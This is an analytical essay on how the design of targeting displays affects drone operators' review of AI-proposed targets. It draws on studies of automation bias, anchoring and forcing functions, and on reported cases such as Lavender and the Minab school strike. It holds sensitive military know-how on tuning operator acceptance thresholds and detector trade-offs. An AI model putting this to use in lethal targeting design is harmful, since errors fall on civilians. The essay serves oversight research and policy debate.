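Suppose an operator thinks there is a probability p that a proposal is wrong. Let W be the harm of attacking a wrong object, L the harm of losing a valid target, and E the extra work of rejecting compared with accepting, all on the same scale. Rejecting is worth it to the operator when

p × W > (1 − p) × L + E

or, rearranged, when

p > (L + E) ÷ (W + L)

If a wrong attack is nine times as bad as a lost target, and drawing a box feels half as bad to the operator as losing a target, the four possible arrangements give these results.

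| When the operator has to draw a box | E | The operator rejects if the chance of a mistake is above |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 10% |
| Only to reject | 0.5 | 15% |
| Only to accept | −0.5 | 5% |
| For either answer | 0 | 10% |

If only one answer, accept or reject, requires extra work, operators become more likely to choose the other, whether or not the proposal is right. This changes their criterion but not their sensitivity. When both answers require drawing a box, the threshold is the same as with no drawing. Drawing then helps only if it makes the operator look at the image and form a better estimate of p.

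The formula uses the harms as the operator perceives them, which may differ from the actual harms. A tired operator who thinks of the attack as the computer's decision may give W too little weight, in which case a few seconds of work affect the choice more than they should.

A designer could make rejection harder than acceptance without meaning to. For example, the manufacturer may want corrected boxes to retrain the detector, and so require operators to draw one whenever they mark a mistake. The opposite problem arises if both answers require a box but an attack needs approval. The operator can then prevent the attack by doing nothing, so in practice only acceptance requires drawing.

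### When only rejection takes work

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of making rejection harder. They showed 2,784 online participants ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions, which the participants believed an AI had extracted. Participants had to say whether the figure was correct, and half of them also had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong.

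The experimenters chose the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They made the first three either all correct or all wrong to test whether first impressions mattered. They scored only the other seven, four of which were wrong.

Participants who had to supply corrections accepted more of the wrong figures but rejected fewer of the right ones. They handled 68% of the figures correctly, compared with 66% for the other group (p = .028). Accuracy did not differ between the groups in a regression that adjusted for participants' characteristics, their attitudes to AI and the time they took.

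The abstract makes the requirement look worse than the full results do. It reports that the requirement reduced engagement and led people to accept more incorrect suggestions, but omits its effect on accuracy and the correct figures it kept people from marking as errors. Marking fewer errors also doesn't necessarily mean being less engaged, since some of the marks that disappeared were mistakes.

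The result looks like a shift in the criterion for accepting a figure, and the value of that shift depends on how common errors are. With four wrong figures and three right ones, accuracy stays the same if acceptance rises by three percentage points for wrong figures and four for right ones. If a targeting display had the same effect and one proposal in ten was wrong, operators would miss 12 fewer valid targets for every extra wrong attack. That would be a bad exchange if a wrong attack is more than 12 times as bad as a missed valid target.

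Beck and colleagues describe the tendency to avoid work as weak, but typing a number is a small task. They also warn that ten tables may be too few to show the effects of fatigue. A chance of a bonus for the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. People who disliked AI and automation caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. Suspicion helped in this test because most of the scored figures were wrong, so rejecting them all would have scored 57% and accepting them all 43%. With a detector that is right nine times in ten, the same suspicion could make operators less accurate.

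Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the ones marked as wrong. On a drone, the operator could refuse a proposal with one press, and someone else could draw the correct box later from the recording. Refusing would then be as easy as approving, and the manufacturer would still get its training data.

### Drawing, adjusting and confirming

"Redrawing" can mean two different tasks, and both differ from confirming a box.

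| Task | What is on the screen at the start | The least an operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing | The image without boxes | Find an object and mark it |
| Adjusting | The proposed box | Nudge one edge |
| Confirming | The proposed box | Press "approve" |

Most evidence on how long these tasks take comes from people who label pictures to train detectors. *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation* (2017) reports that drawing a box takes about 25.5 seconds, and checking it another 9, with the traditional method of clicking on the box's imaginary corners. The paper's newer method is to click on the object's own highest, lowest, leftmost and rightmost points. Trained staff using this method took 7.4 seconds per box for *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018), a large collection of labelled pictures.

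A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour covers about 200 metres in 7.4 seconds and 700 metres in 25.5 seconds, so the slower method would use up about a third of Underdog's 2,000-metre lock-on range. But lock-on doesn't need a tight box. The pilot in the Underdog test only had to put a cursor on a car, which is a quick form of drawing on an unmarked image.

Confirming a proposed box is much faster than drawing one. *LOST* (2019), a paper on annotation software, describes a project in which people only accepted or rejected proposed boxes, which cut their working time by a factor of six to nine. Detectors trained on the results scored 58% on a standard test, compared with 66% for detectors trained on hand-drawn boxes. The project counted a box as correct if the area it shared with the ideal box was more than half of the total area the two covered. A box that meets this standard can still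 include a large area beside the target.

Adjusting a machine's proposal is usually faster than redrawing it, but not always. In *Rapid Object Annotation* (2024), labelling six videos took 37 minutes when software carried each box forward from frame to frame, while drawing a box in every frame would have taken an estimated two and a half hours. *A clinical evaluation of the performance of five commercial artificial intelligence contouring systems* tested software that outlines organs on medical scans, and found that correcting its outlines saved 64% to 99% of the time needed to draw them by hand. But the slowest corrections took 206 seconds, about as long as drawing, and for some organs it could be faster to start again.

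### How a proposed outline affects the corrected one

People who adjust a proposal tend to stop too early, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Radiotherapy is a good test of this because doctors regularly correct outlines that software has drawn.

In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) had 13 physicians correct outlines of the area to treat in patients with bladder cancer. Each physician corrected three versions of every outline, each drawn by a different algorithm, in separate sessions and without knowing which algorithm had drawn it. The experimenters examined 13 short stretches where two of the algorithms differed by more than five millimetres. They chose stretches near landmarks such as bone so they could work out where the outline should have been.

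After physicians corrected the algorithm's outlines, about 70% of its error remained on average. The best physician left 43% of the error, and the worst did not reduce it at all. In 151 of 169 comparisons, the outline that was worse before correction was still worse afterwards.

The physicians made larger changes to the worse outline in 119 of the 169 comparisons, but these changes were still too small. Physicians with at least two years' experience of outlining left somewhat less of the error than the others did. No group in the experiment drew from scratch, so part of the remaining error may be because these stretches were hard to see.

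*Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025) compared drawing with adjusting, but with only two oncologists. The oncologists outlined the prostate and nearby organs by hand, then corrected AI outlines of the same patients two months later. The researchers used the Dice coefficient to measure how closely two outlines matched. It is twice the area the outlines share divided by the sum of their areas, so identical outlines score 1.

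| Match between prostate outlines | Drawn by hand | Adjusted from the AI's outline |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two oncologists | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| First oncologist and expert reference | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Second oncologist and expert reference | 0.83 | 0.80 |

The AI's outlines scored 0.74 against the reference, so the oncologists' adjustments improved them, but the results were still less accurate than the outlines the oncologists drew by hand. Yet the oncologists agreed with each other more when adjusting the AI's outlines than when drawing by hand. So if two drone operators adjust the same box and get similar results, their agreement is weak evidence that the box is right.

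Arjmandi and colleagues point out that the oncologists may have decided that the outlines were good enough and that further work would not help the patient, rather than being biased. For the bladder and the heads of the thigh bones, which have clear edges, adjusted outlines were generally at least as accurate as hand-drawn ones.

Another result more strongly favours adjusting a proposal. In *Comprehensive clinical evaluation of deep learning-based auto-segmentation for radiotherapy*, oncologists outlined organs and treatment areas for cervical cancer. Starting from an automatic proposal cut their median time from 82 minutes to 51 and raised the average match with a reference outline from 0.76 to 0.82. A proposal can therefore make the final outline better or worse, depending on how good the proposal is and how well people do the task without it.

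### A well-drawn box around the wrong object

Redrawing can catch a box that surrounds a shadow or a pile of debris, because the operator has to find an object to draw around. It does much less to catch a tractor that the software has labelled a tank, because an operator who believes the label can still draw an accurate box around the tractor. The drawing shows that the operator has located the object, but not that they have checked what it is or whose it is.

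The errors in Beck's experiment similarly differed in how often participants caught them. Participants caught 82% of figures with mistaken digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong cell of the table. They caught only 31% of figures that were in the right place but broke the rules for what counted as company emissions. Comparing a figure with a table is easier than judging whether it is the right kind of figure.

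A proposal can also influence whom people identify when they have little visual evidence. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, participants had to pick out a terrorist from a set of people. Nobody who worked without help chose person C. When the experimenters said that an AI had identified C as the terrorist, 35% chose C, more than chose anyone else. Those participants could still have drawn an accurate box around C if the task had required it.

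To check what an object is, the operator has to try to identify it. For example, the display could mark the object without a label and require the operator to choose between "tank", "truck", "tractor" and "can't tell" before the software's label appears. This takes less time than drawing a box, although it still doesn't establish whose vehicle it is.

None of these studies tested redrawing with weapon operators. A direct test could give operators the same scenes in four versions, with redrawing required for acceptance, for rejection, for both or for neither. The planted mistakes would need to include both boxes around nothing and boxes around the wrong kind of object, and the experimenters would need to report H and F separately for each kind. Otherwise, a large improvement on empty boxes could hide that operators were still accepting boxes around the wrong objects, such as tractors.

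### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing functions are measures that interrupt a quick decision and prompt a more careful one. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a rule that a doctor must consider a second diagnosis before settling on the first.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such measures on people receiving AI advice. They analysed results from 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was right about 75% of the time. Its errors came from failing to recognise the most important ingredient, much as a detector can miss an object.

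Some participants saw the suggestion at once, with an explanation. In the forcing designs, participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own decision before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear. Each participant used two of the study's designs. The results below are for the task of choosing which ingredient to replace.

| | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
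|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Correct overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with the forcing designs, but they still did much worse on the questions where the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. The designs made no clear difference to overall accuracy. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the figures imply that when the AI was right, participants answered about 72% of questions correctly if they saw the suggestion at once, and 67% with the forcing designs.

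Judging by these rates, participants seem to have become slightly better with forcing at telling good suggestions from bad ones (d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5) and more cautious (c rose from about −0.5 to −0.2). The drop from 72% to 67% in acceptance of correct suggestions is a rough estimate and could be due to chance. But if it is real and one proposal in ten is wrong, the forcing designs would lead to 1.6 fewer wrong acceptances per 100 proposals and 4.5 fewer correct ones.

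The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show whether a designer should choose a delay, a button or a decision made in advance. Participants found the forcing designs more complex than seeing the suggestion immediately. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A manufacturer that chooses the display operators prefer could therefore choose the one that lets through the most mistakes.

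Buçinca and colleagues also split participants into two halves by how much they said they enjoyed demanding thought. With the forcing designs, both halves were better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. Only the half that enjoyed demanding thought more also improved on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement.

### Writing down a reason

The clearest improvement in judgement comes from an experiment on written reasons. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), students on a university data science course wrote a short research proposal and received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four suggestions were sound, and four had deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with false references or an irrelevant data source. In the main comparison, 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click, while another 64 also had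 to write a brief reason for each decision.

| | Clicks only | Clicks and written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted (H) | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted (F) | 65% | 41% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.6 | −0.4 |

The small rise in acceptance of sound suggestions was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that caution led students to reject good advice. Students had to give a reason whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion, so neither was the easy answer. In Beck's experiment, where only rejection took work, people accepted more of the errors. The inequality predicts this contrast if writing a reason improves the estimate of p, although the two tasks are too different to compare directly.

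Requiring extra clicks alone made little difference. Of the students who had to decide on each suggestion separately, 31% accepted all eight, compared with 32% of another group who could accept everything at once. When students had to give written reasons, the share was 16%, though the difference from 31% fell just short of statistical significance (p = .068). The results still give reason not to count an added "Are you sure?" button as a safeguard.

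Many of the students' reasons were shallow. They justified accepting flawed suggestions with phrases such as "worth adding", and some wrote the same few words for every flawed suggestion they rejected. Other students made the right choice by luck. Among those who rejected the invented theory, 24 wrote that it did not fit their argument, and only 14 mentioned that it might be false. An operator's written reasons for approving an attack could similarly make the decision look more careful than it was.

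Tao and colleagues can't tell whether the students benefited from the writing itself or just from the extra time. The students may also have taken the request for reasons as a hint that some suggestions were bad, though if they had only become more suspicious, they would probably have rejected more of the sound ones too. Half the suggestions were flawed, far more than a good detector would produce, and the students were judging changes to their own work.

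An operator cannot type a sentence while steering a diving drone, but could pick a reason from a short list, such as "gun barrel visible" or "tracks visible". This is quick, but the operator is again only clicking, and may learn to press the first item every time. A spoken reason might avoid this, particularly if a second person hears it and can object. Tao's results concern written sentences, so they do not support either alternative.

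### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

An operator who judges the image before seeing the software's answer can't anchor on that answer. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier work in which people made better decisions when they judged first. But people who judge first can still defer to the software once they see its answer.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, report two experiments framed as drone warfare. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. After they answered, a robot gave its opinion, and they could change their answer before choosing whether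 to fire a missile.

The robot had told participants at the start that it could make mistakes. Its opinions were random, and it disagreed with participants in half the rounds, whether they were right or wrong.

| | Experiment 1: 135 students | Experiment 2: 423 online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
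| Final answers correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

People also reversed their decision on whether to fire in 62% of the disagreements in the first experiment and 67% in the second. They kept some independence, as they were more likely to change their first answer when it was wrong or when they had felt unsure of it. They were also less willing to abandon an answer of "civilian" than one of "enemy", so the robot's disagreement was more likely to reverse a decision to attack than a decision not to.

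The experiment doesn't show whether deciding first helps, because every participant decided before hearing the robot's opinion. A group that heard it at the start might have followed it even more often. Participants also had to rely on memory because they could not look at the symbol again, whereas a drone operator who disagrees with the software can go back to the video. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task was not meant to resemble real target identification. None of their samples was military, and the West Point cadets, who also answered before receiving advice, changed their answers much less often.

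Whether the display lets operators change their answer after a disagreement may matter as much as the order. Suppose operators working alone would identify as tanks 80% of real tanks and 20% of the objects that the software wrongly labels as tanks. If an attack requires the operator's first answer to match the software's, H is 80% and F is 20%. Now suppose operators can switch to the software's answer, and do so in 58% of disagreements, as in the first experiment. H rises to about 92%, but F rises to 67%, and d′ falls from about 1.7 to 0.95. For every 100 proposals, ten of them wrong, wrong attacks would rise from two to 6.7, and lost targets would fall from 18 to 7.5.

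A designer who wants an independent check therefore has to keep the operator's first answer. If that answer disagrees with the software's, the software could hold fire, fly closer or ask another person, rather than immediately let the operator change it. This approach loses valid targets, and it assumes that the operator can find the object without help. If the software marks a dot a kilometre away that the operator can't identify, the display needs a "can't tell" option, or the operator will guess.

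### Delay, annoyance and habit

The written reasons in Tao's experiment more than doubled decision time. Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, the median rose from about 15 seconds per suggestion to 37. An extra 22 seconds may be acceptable when the target is a parked truck and the drone can circle, but not when the drone is already diving.

If redrawing makes operators run out of time, it cancels attacks whether they are right or wrong. This is the same effect as in the earlier example of unanswered proposals, where requiring approval meant losing 18 valid targets for each wrong attack avoided. A test that counted only wrong attacks would make this look like better judgement.

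Operators may find ways around a step that annoys them. If the software accepts any change to the box as an adjustment, an operator can move one edge by a pixel and carry on. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* warns that too much disruption can also overload people and make them perform worse. A drone operator already has to steer and watch for other people near the target.

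These experiments were too short to show whether people get used to a forcing measure. Beck's participants checked ten tables, Tao's students judged eight suggestions, and Buçinca's participants spent about 15 minutes on 26 questions. The students' copied reasons are a hint that the effort can become routine even within one session. An operator who has redrawn 500 correct boxes may trace the 501st without thinking about what is inside it. To test this, an experimenter would have to follow operators for weeks and plant mistakes both at the start and late in that period.

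Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective measures only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. A targeting display could require the operator to name the object only when the confidence score is low, or when the second most likely label is civilian. That would save time and might slow habit formation. But it would also let the operator approve the software's high-confidence mistakes with a simple "yes", so the display would need to require naming for some high-confidence proposals chosen at random.

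## Whether laboratory results hold for operators in combat

None of the display experiments took place in combat. To apply one of them to a drone operator, a designer has to assume that:

1. the operator's task is similar to the participants' task
2. the operator has about as much time
3. the software is wrong about as often, and in the same ways
4. the operator resembles the participants
5. the stakes affect the operator's decisions in a similar way.

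A designer needs all five assumptions to reuse a number, such as the share of wrong proposals that people accept, but can assume less when only finding out which of two displays is better. Suppose people accept 80% of wrong proposals with display A and 40% with display B, and combat raises operators' readiness to accept by half a standard deviation with both. The rates rise to 91% and 60%, but B is still better. The ranking can change only if combat raises or lowers acceptance more with one display than with the other.

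### A moving picture that may cut out

Most participants in the laboratory studies judged a still picture, a table or a text, and had no other task. A drone operator watches video that becomes clearer as the drone approaches the target, then cuts out when the link fails.

Suppose a drone flies at 100 kilometres per hour towards a truck seven metres long, parked side-on. Its camera has a 90-degree field of view and an image 1,280 pixels wide. The truck's length on the screen, in pixels, is then

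truck length × 1,280 ÷ (2 × distance)

and the same formula gives a person's height. If the link fails 150 metres from the truck, the operator sees this:

| Distance | Time until the link fails | Length of the truck | Height of a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 31 seconds | 4 pixels | 1 pixel |
| 500 m | 13 seconds | 9 pixels | 2 pixels |
| 250 m | 4 seconds | 18 pixels | 5 pixels |
| 150 m | 0 seconds | 30 pixels | 8 pixels |

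The image of the truck doubles in size in about the last five seconds. An operator can decide early from a poor picture or wait for a better one, but the link may drop before they decide. A still photograph doesn't force this choice. It also leaves out movement, which can help to identify a vehicle, and the break-up of the image, which makes identification harder.

The second virtual-reality experiment by Gardony and colleagues came closest to simulating a failing link, because a trial could end without warning. Soldiers decided much faster than in the first experiment and made more errors on clear uniforms. But the researchers had also added a points score, so the threat of a sudden ending may explain only part of the change. If that threat does raise errors, experiments with still pictures probably underestimate them.

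### Time pressure

Boussemart and colleagues studied the effect of a sudden deadline on 16 people, mostly students, who were matching missiles to missions. They could ask software for a plan, which met the fixed requirements but was usually not the best possible. Participants had five minutes in the calm version. In the other version, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to plan again.

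The odds of using the software more often were twice as high under time pressure (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42), and performance did not differ significantly. Time pressure may have made participants rely more on the software, but the new orders also gave them a second plan to make, so they had more occasions to ask for help. Because the software never produced an invalid plan, the experiment can't show whether haste leads people to accept invalid plans.

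Several participants said afterwards that they should have used the software when the orders changed but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. Time pressure can therefore also keep people from using software that could help them, at least if they have had little practice with it.

In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell directly measured attacks on wrong targets. Twelve people, recruited for their drone, military or pilot experience, each supervised four simulated drones sent to destroy air defences. Occasionally, a chat message cancelled a target, but a participant who overlooked the message could still destroy that target.

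Each participant completed one session with seven unexpected events and a harder one with 13. In total, participants destroyed one cancelled target in the easier sessions and seven in the harder ones (p = .034). They had at most 24 chances to make this mistake in the easier sessions and 36 in the harder ones, so the error rates were at least 4% and 19%. The rates may have been higher because some participants never got a drone to the cancelled target.

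The experiment also compared four displays, with only three people using each. On one, the software gave up to 30 seconds' warning, then armed and fired the weapons unless the participant vetoed this. Cummings and Mitchell saw signs of automation bias in this group, which destroyed more cancelled targets than two of the other groups. But the people with the plainest display, who had to fire every weapon themselves, also destroyed more than those two groups. The differences between the four displays were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence against giving operators only a veto.

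Overall scores are more informative about whether display rankings carry over. In the easier sessions, the four displays produced similar scores. In the harder ones, participants did worst with a display that highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes. They kept asking to postpone targets, which added to their work. They also treated predictions for 10 to 15 minutes ahead as just as certain as those for the next five, which they had not done when less busy.

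Participants had to remember how uncertain each prediction was because the display did not show it, which is a reason to put uncertainty on the screen. More broadly, a display that works as well as others in a quiet laboratory may be the worst when operators are overloaded, although a formal test found no significant effect of workload on the ranking of displays.

Sometimes operators have too little time for any display to help. According to a transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Singapore's delegate argued that a person probably cannot intervene meaningfully in air defence when threats arrive within seconds.

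### Why operators catch fewer rare mistakes

Experimenters often have the software give wrong advice far more often than an army would tolerate. Half of the advice was wrong in Tao's writing experiment, and a quarter was wrong in Buçinca's. If a detector is wrong once in 100 proposals and an operator judges 20 a day, the operator receives one wrong proposal every five days on average.

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in simulated X-ray images of luggage. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when one image in 100 did. Some of the increase comes from people stopping the search sooner, because a quick "no" has nearly always been right. An operator who checks target boxes for mistakes likewise finds that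 a quick "yes" is nearly always right.

Even an operator who reasons perfectly would catch a smaller share of the machine's mistakes when they are rare, because an unconvincing image is then more likely to show a real target. The formula for the best criterion shows how large this effect can be, for example when d′ is 2 and a wrong attack is nine times as bad as a lost target.

| Share of proposals that are wrong | Best criterion (c) | Wrong proposals accepted (F) | Wrong attacks per 1,000 proposals |
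|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 | 2% | 9 |
| 10% | 0 | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | −1.2 | 58% | 6 |

The operator recognises mistakes equally well in all three rows. An experimenter who makes half the proposals wrong would measure an F of 2%, but a designer who expected the same F in the field would be badly mistaken.

Accepting 58% of wrong proposals isn't necessarily a failure, because the last row has the fewest wrong attacks. It becomes dangerous if the detector gets worse and the operator doesn't notice. If snow or decoys raise the share of wrong proposals from 1% to 10% and the operator keeps the same criterion, wrong attacks rise from 6 per 1,000 proposals to 58, compared with 16 for an operator who adjusts. A display that warned of the change could therefore prevent many wrong attacks, even if operators got no better at telling real targets from false ones. For the display to give that warning,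 someone has to keep checking how often the detector is right.

### Aids that miss and aids that raise false alarms

A detector with a high threshold that leaves real targets unmarked can have the same overall accuracy as one with a low threshold that puts boxes around tractors and shadows.

Researchers distinguish two responses to automated aids. Compliance means acting when the aid signals something, and reliance means relaxing when it gives no signal. In theory, misses reduce reliance, so people look around more for themselves, while false alarms reduce compliance, so people ignore correct signals too. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that misses mainly reduced reliance, but false alarms reduced both and did more harm to performance overall.

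*Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors in a Simulated Drone Collision* (2026) examines how an imperfect automated aid's tendency towards one kind of error affects people's trust in it and dependence on it while they try to avoid drone collisions.

Such work can show designers of targeting displays how people adapt to an aid's errors, but not which error to prefer. In collision avoidance, a false alarm causes a detour, while a miss may lead to the loss of the drone. When a detector marks targets, a false alarm may lead to a civilian's death, while a miss often means only a lost opportunity. If the detector marks civilians instead, a miss is the error that may kill someone.

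This also limits what a designer can conclude from experiments with a fixed detector. Suppose operators accept few false boxes because they have seen hundreds of them. If an engineer raises the detector's threshold to remove most of those boxes, the operators will probably trust it more and may accept a larger share of the false boxes that remain.

### Trained people and real stakes

The results of the student experiments may apply to soldiers despite their training. West Point cadets did follow wrong advice less often than the public, which is some evidence that training helps. But experienced airline pilots also accepted risky routes from a computer and followed wrong advice about ice.

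Experience with a machine can make people more willing to accept its output. In the strike-planning experiment, one participant was a very experienced US Air Force officer who was used to planning flights with a computer. The officer trusted the software and considered its imperfect plan good enough, while some participants refused to use the software because they thought they could do better by hand. Boussemart and colleagues recruited most of their participants at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and they suggest that people there tend to be technically minded and attentive to detail. Such students might be less willing to accept a machine's output than the officers they stand in for.

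No experiment can reproduce the stakes of combat. The best performer in the strike-planning experiment won a $60 gift certificate, and the best in the drone-supervision experiment won $50. An operator who might kill a family could take much more care than the participants did. But an operator whose friends are under fire has a strong reason not to let a target go, and fear can make anyone hurry.

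Holding people accountable seems to reduce their errors. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Military operators are accountable too, but what they are accountable for depends on the unit. A commander who questions operators about every missed target but never about wrongly accepted ones will push them towards accepting the machine's proposals.

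The stakes of combat may affect some displays more than others. If two displays both require approval, fear of a mistake should make operators demand more evidence before approving a target on either one. If the weapon fires unless the operator vetoes the target, the same fear could make the operator reluctant to intervene, and the weapon would fire. Experiments with small prizes are therefore a poorer guide to vetoes than to, say, the choice between showing one box and several.

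### Lavender

These assumptions would be unnecessary if armies published which targets operators approved and refused in the field, and what each target turned out to be. The best-known reports contain much less information.

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. The report relied on six unnamed intelligence officers. One reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. According to the officers, the army knew that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong.

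The Israeli army disputes this account. In a statement The Guardian published that month, it denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts must independently check whether each target meets the legal conditions for an attack.

The two accounts conflict on what Lavender is, but only partly on the reviews. The army described what its rules require, and the officer described what one person did at one stage of the war, so both could be true. Finding out how typical the 20 seconds were would require the system's records of how long each review took.

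What the officer checked matters more than how long the check took. Checking the person's sex will catch the error if the software marks a woman by mistake, but it can't reveal that a marked man has no connection with an armed group. For errors of that second kind, d′ is zero whether the check lasts 20 seconds or 20 minutes.

Lavender also differs from a target box because the officers were judging a person's identity from intelligence records, not an object in a video. Their reported behaviour is a reason to worry about quick approvals, but it isn't evidence that any particular display works better.

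### Maven and the school in Minab

The US military's Maven system, made by Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose targets. The United States used it in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

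Press reports that cite US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not released its findings as of 26 November. Palantir maintains that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

The deaths are therefore much better established than their cause. The public evidence doesn't settle whether the software proposed the school as a target, what the screen showed, or whether anyone could have spotted the mistake on it. The reported causes would also need different remedies. Better displays might reduce reliance on the software and could help with old intelligence, but if someone saw a warning and ignored it, the display had already worked as intended.

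The pace of the strikes is weak evidence of hasty reviews. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but if 50 teams worked at the same time, each would have had 72 minutes per target. Staff may also have reviewed many of the targets before the war began.

The strike has still made politicians less willing to accept a person's approval as a sufficient safeguard. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI.

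### What a confidence score can't show

A detector's confidence score applies to the picture the software received. If that picture is old, even a perfectly calibrated score can be useless as a guide to what is at the site today. Software that gives 95% to "military depot" may have correctly classified a ten-year-old picture of a depot that has since become a market.

The chance that the building is a depot now depends on two things:

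chance it is a depot now ≈ chance the classification was right × chance the use has not changed

If 5% of such buildings change their use each year, about 60% (0.95¹⁰) will be unchanged after ten years. The chance that the 95% proposal is still right is then about 0.95 × 0.60, or 57%. The software cannot account for this from the image alone. It also needs the date and an estimate of how fast things change.

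How quickly information about a target goes out of date varies greatly. A picture of a bridge may be useful for years, while a sighting of a parked truck may be useless after an hour. The cancelled targets in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment were a simple case of this problem, since the information about them went out of date during the session and participants sometimes attacked them anyway.

A display could show the age of the data beside each proposal. This could improve d′, the operator's ability to tell right proposals from wrong ones, if the wrong ones rest on old data more often. Suppose ten of 100 proposals are wrong, and seven of those ten rest on pictures more than five years old, compared with nine of the 90 right ones. An operator who orders a new picture for every old one needs 16 new pictures and has a chance to catch seven of the ten mistakes. If right and wrong proposals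 rest on equally old pictures, showing the age would only make the operator more suspicious of all proposals.

The designer also has to choose the right date to display. A target record can include the dates when a camera took the picture, when an analyst last confirmed what it showed, and when someone last saved the file. If the display shows only the date the file was saved, correcting a spelling mistake could make ten-year-old intelligence look new.

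Operators can also easily ignore the printed age of a target's data once they have seen hundreds of old dates beside correct targets. The software could instead block approval until someone has checked a recent picture, which would be a stronger safeguard but would also delay valid attacks. The experiment that added context to recommendations for redirecting surveillance assets gives some indirect support for showing a date, but its participants did not see the age of a target's data.

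The legal duty to verify a target is another reason to check. Sari (2026) divides this duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, determining the target's legal status and establishing that this is the particular person or object in question. Sari argues that the duty concerns the person or object that the weapon engages, and lasts until someone or something has identified it. On that view, an old file does not satisfy the duty, even if it correctly described a building when an analyst wrote it.

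### What the rules require of a display

The most specific rules are in Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. It covers "semi-autonomous" weapons as well as autonomous ones, so it applies to systems that propose targets for an operator to select. The 2023 version, which the think tank CNAS (2023) published with comments, requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, that gives feedback on the system's status, and that provides clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The last two requirements address confusion about which mode a system is in. Such confusion may have contributed to the Patriot system shooting down an F/A-18.

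The directive also calls for data sources that the relevant personnel can understand and audit. An official could cite that clause to argue for showing operators how old a picture is, although the clause does not mention age.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is not legally binding. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias, but it does not address display design.

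A United Nations group of governmental experts has spent years discussing lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), says that states "should" provide "understandable human-machine interfaces" and take measures against automation bias. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July 2026 draft included requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and for testing in realistic and varied conditions. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep the provisions on explainability and on preventing bias.

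The requirement for realistic testing could matter most for displays, because it could produce the evidence that laboratories lack. But a state could meet the requirement by testing how well the detector finds tanks, without measuring how often operators accept its mistakes.

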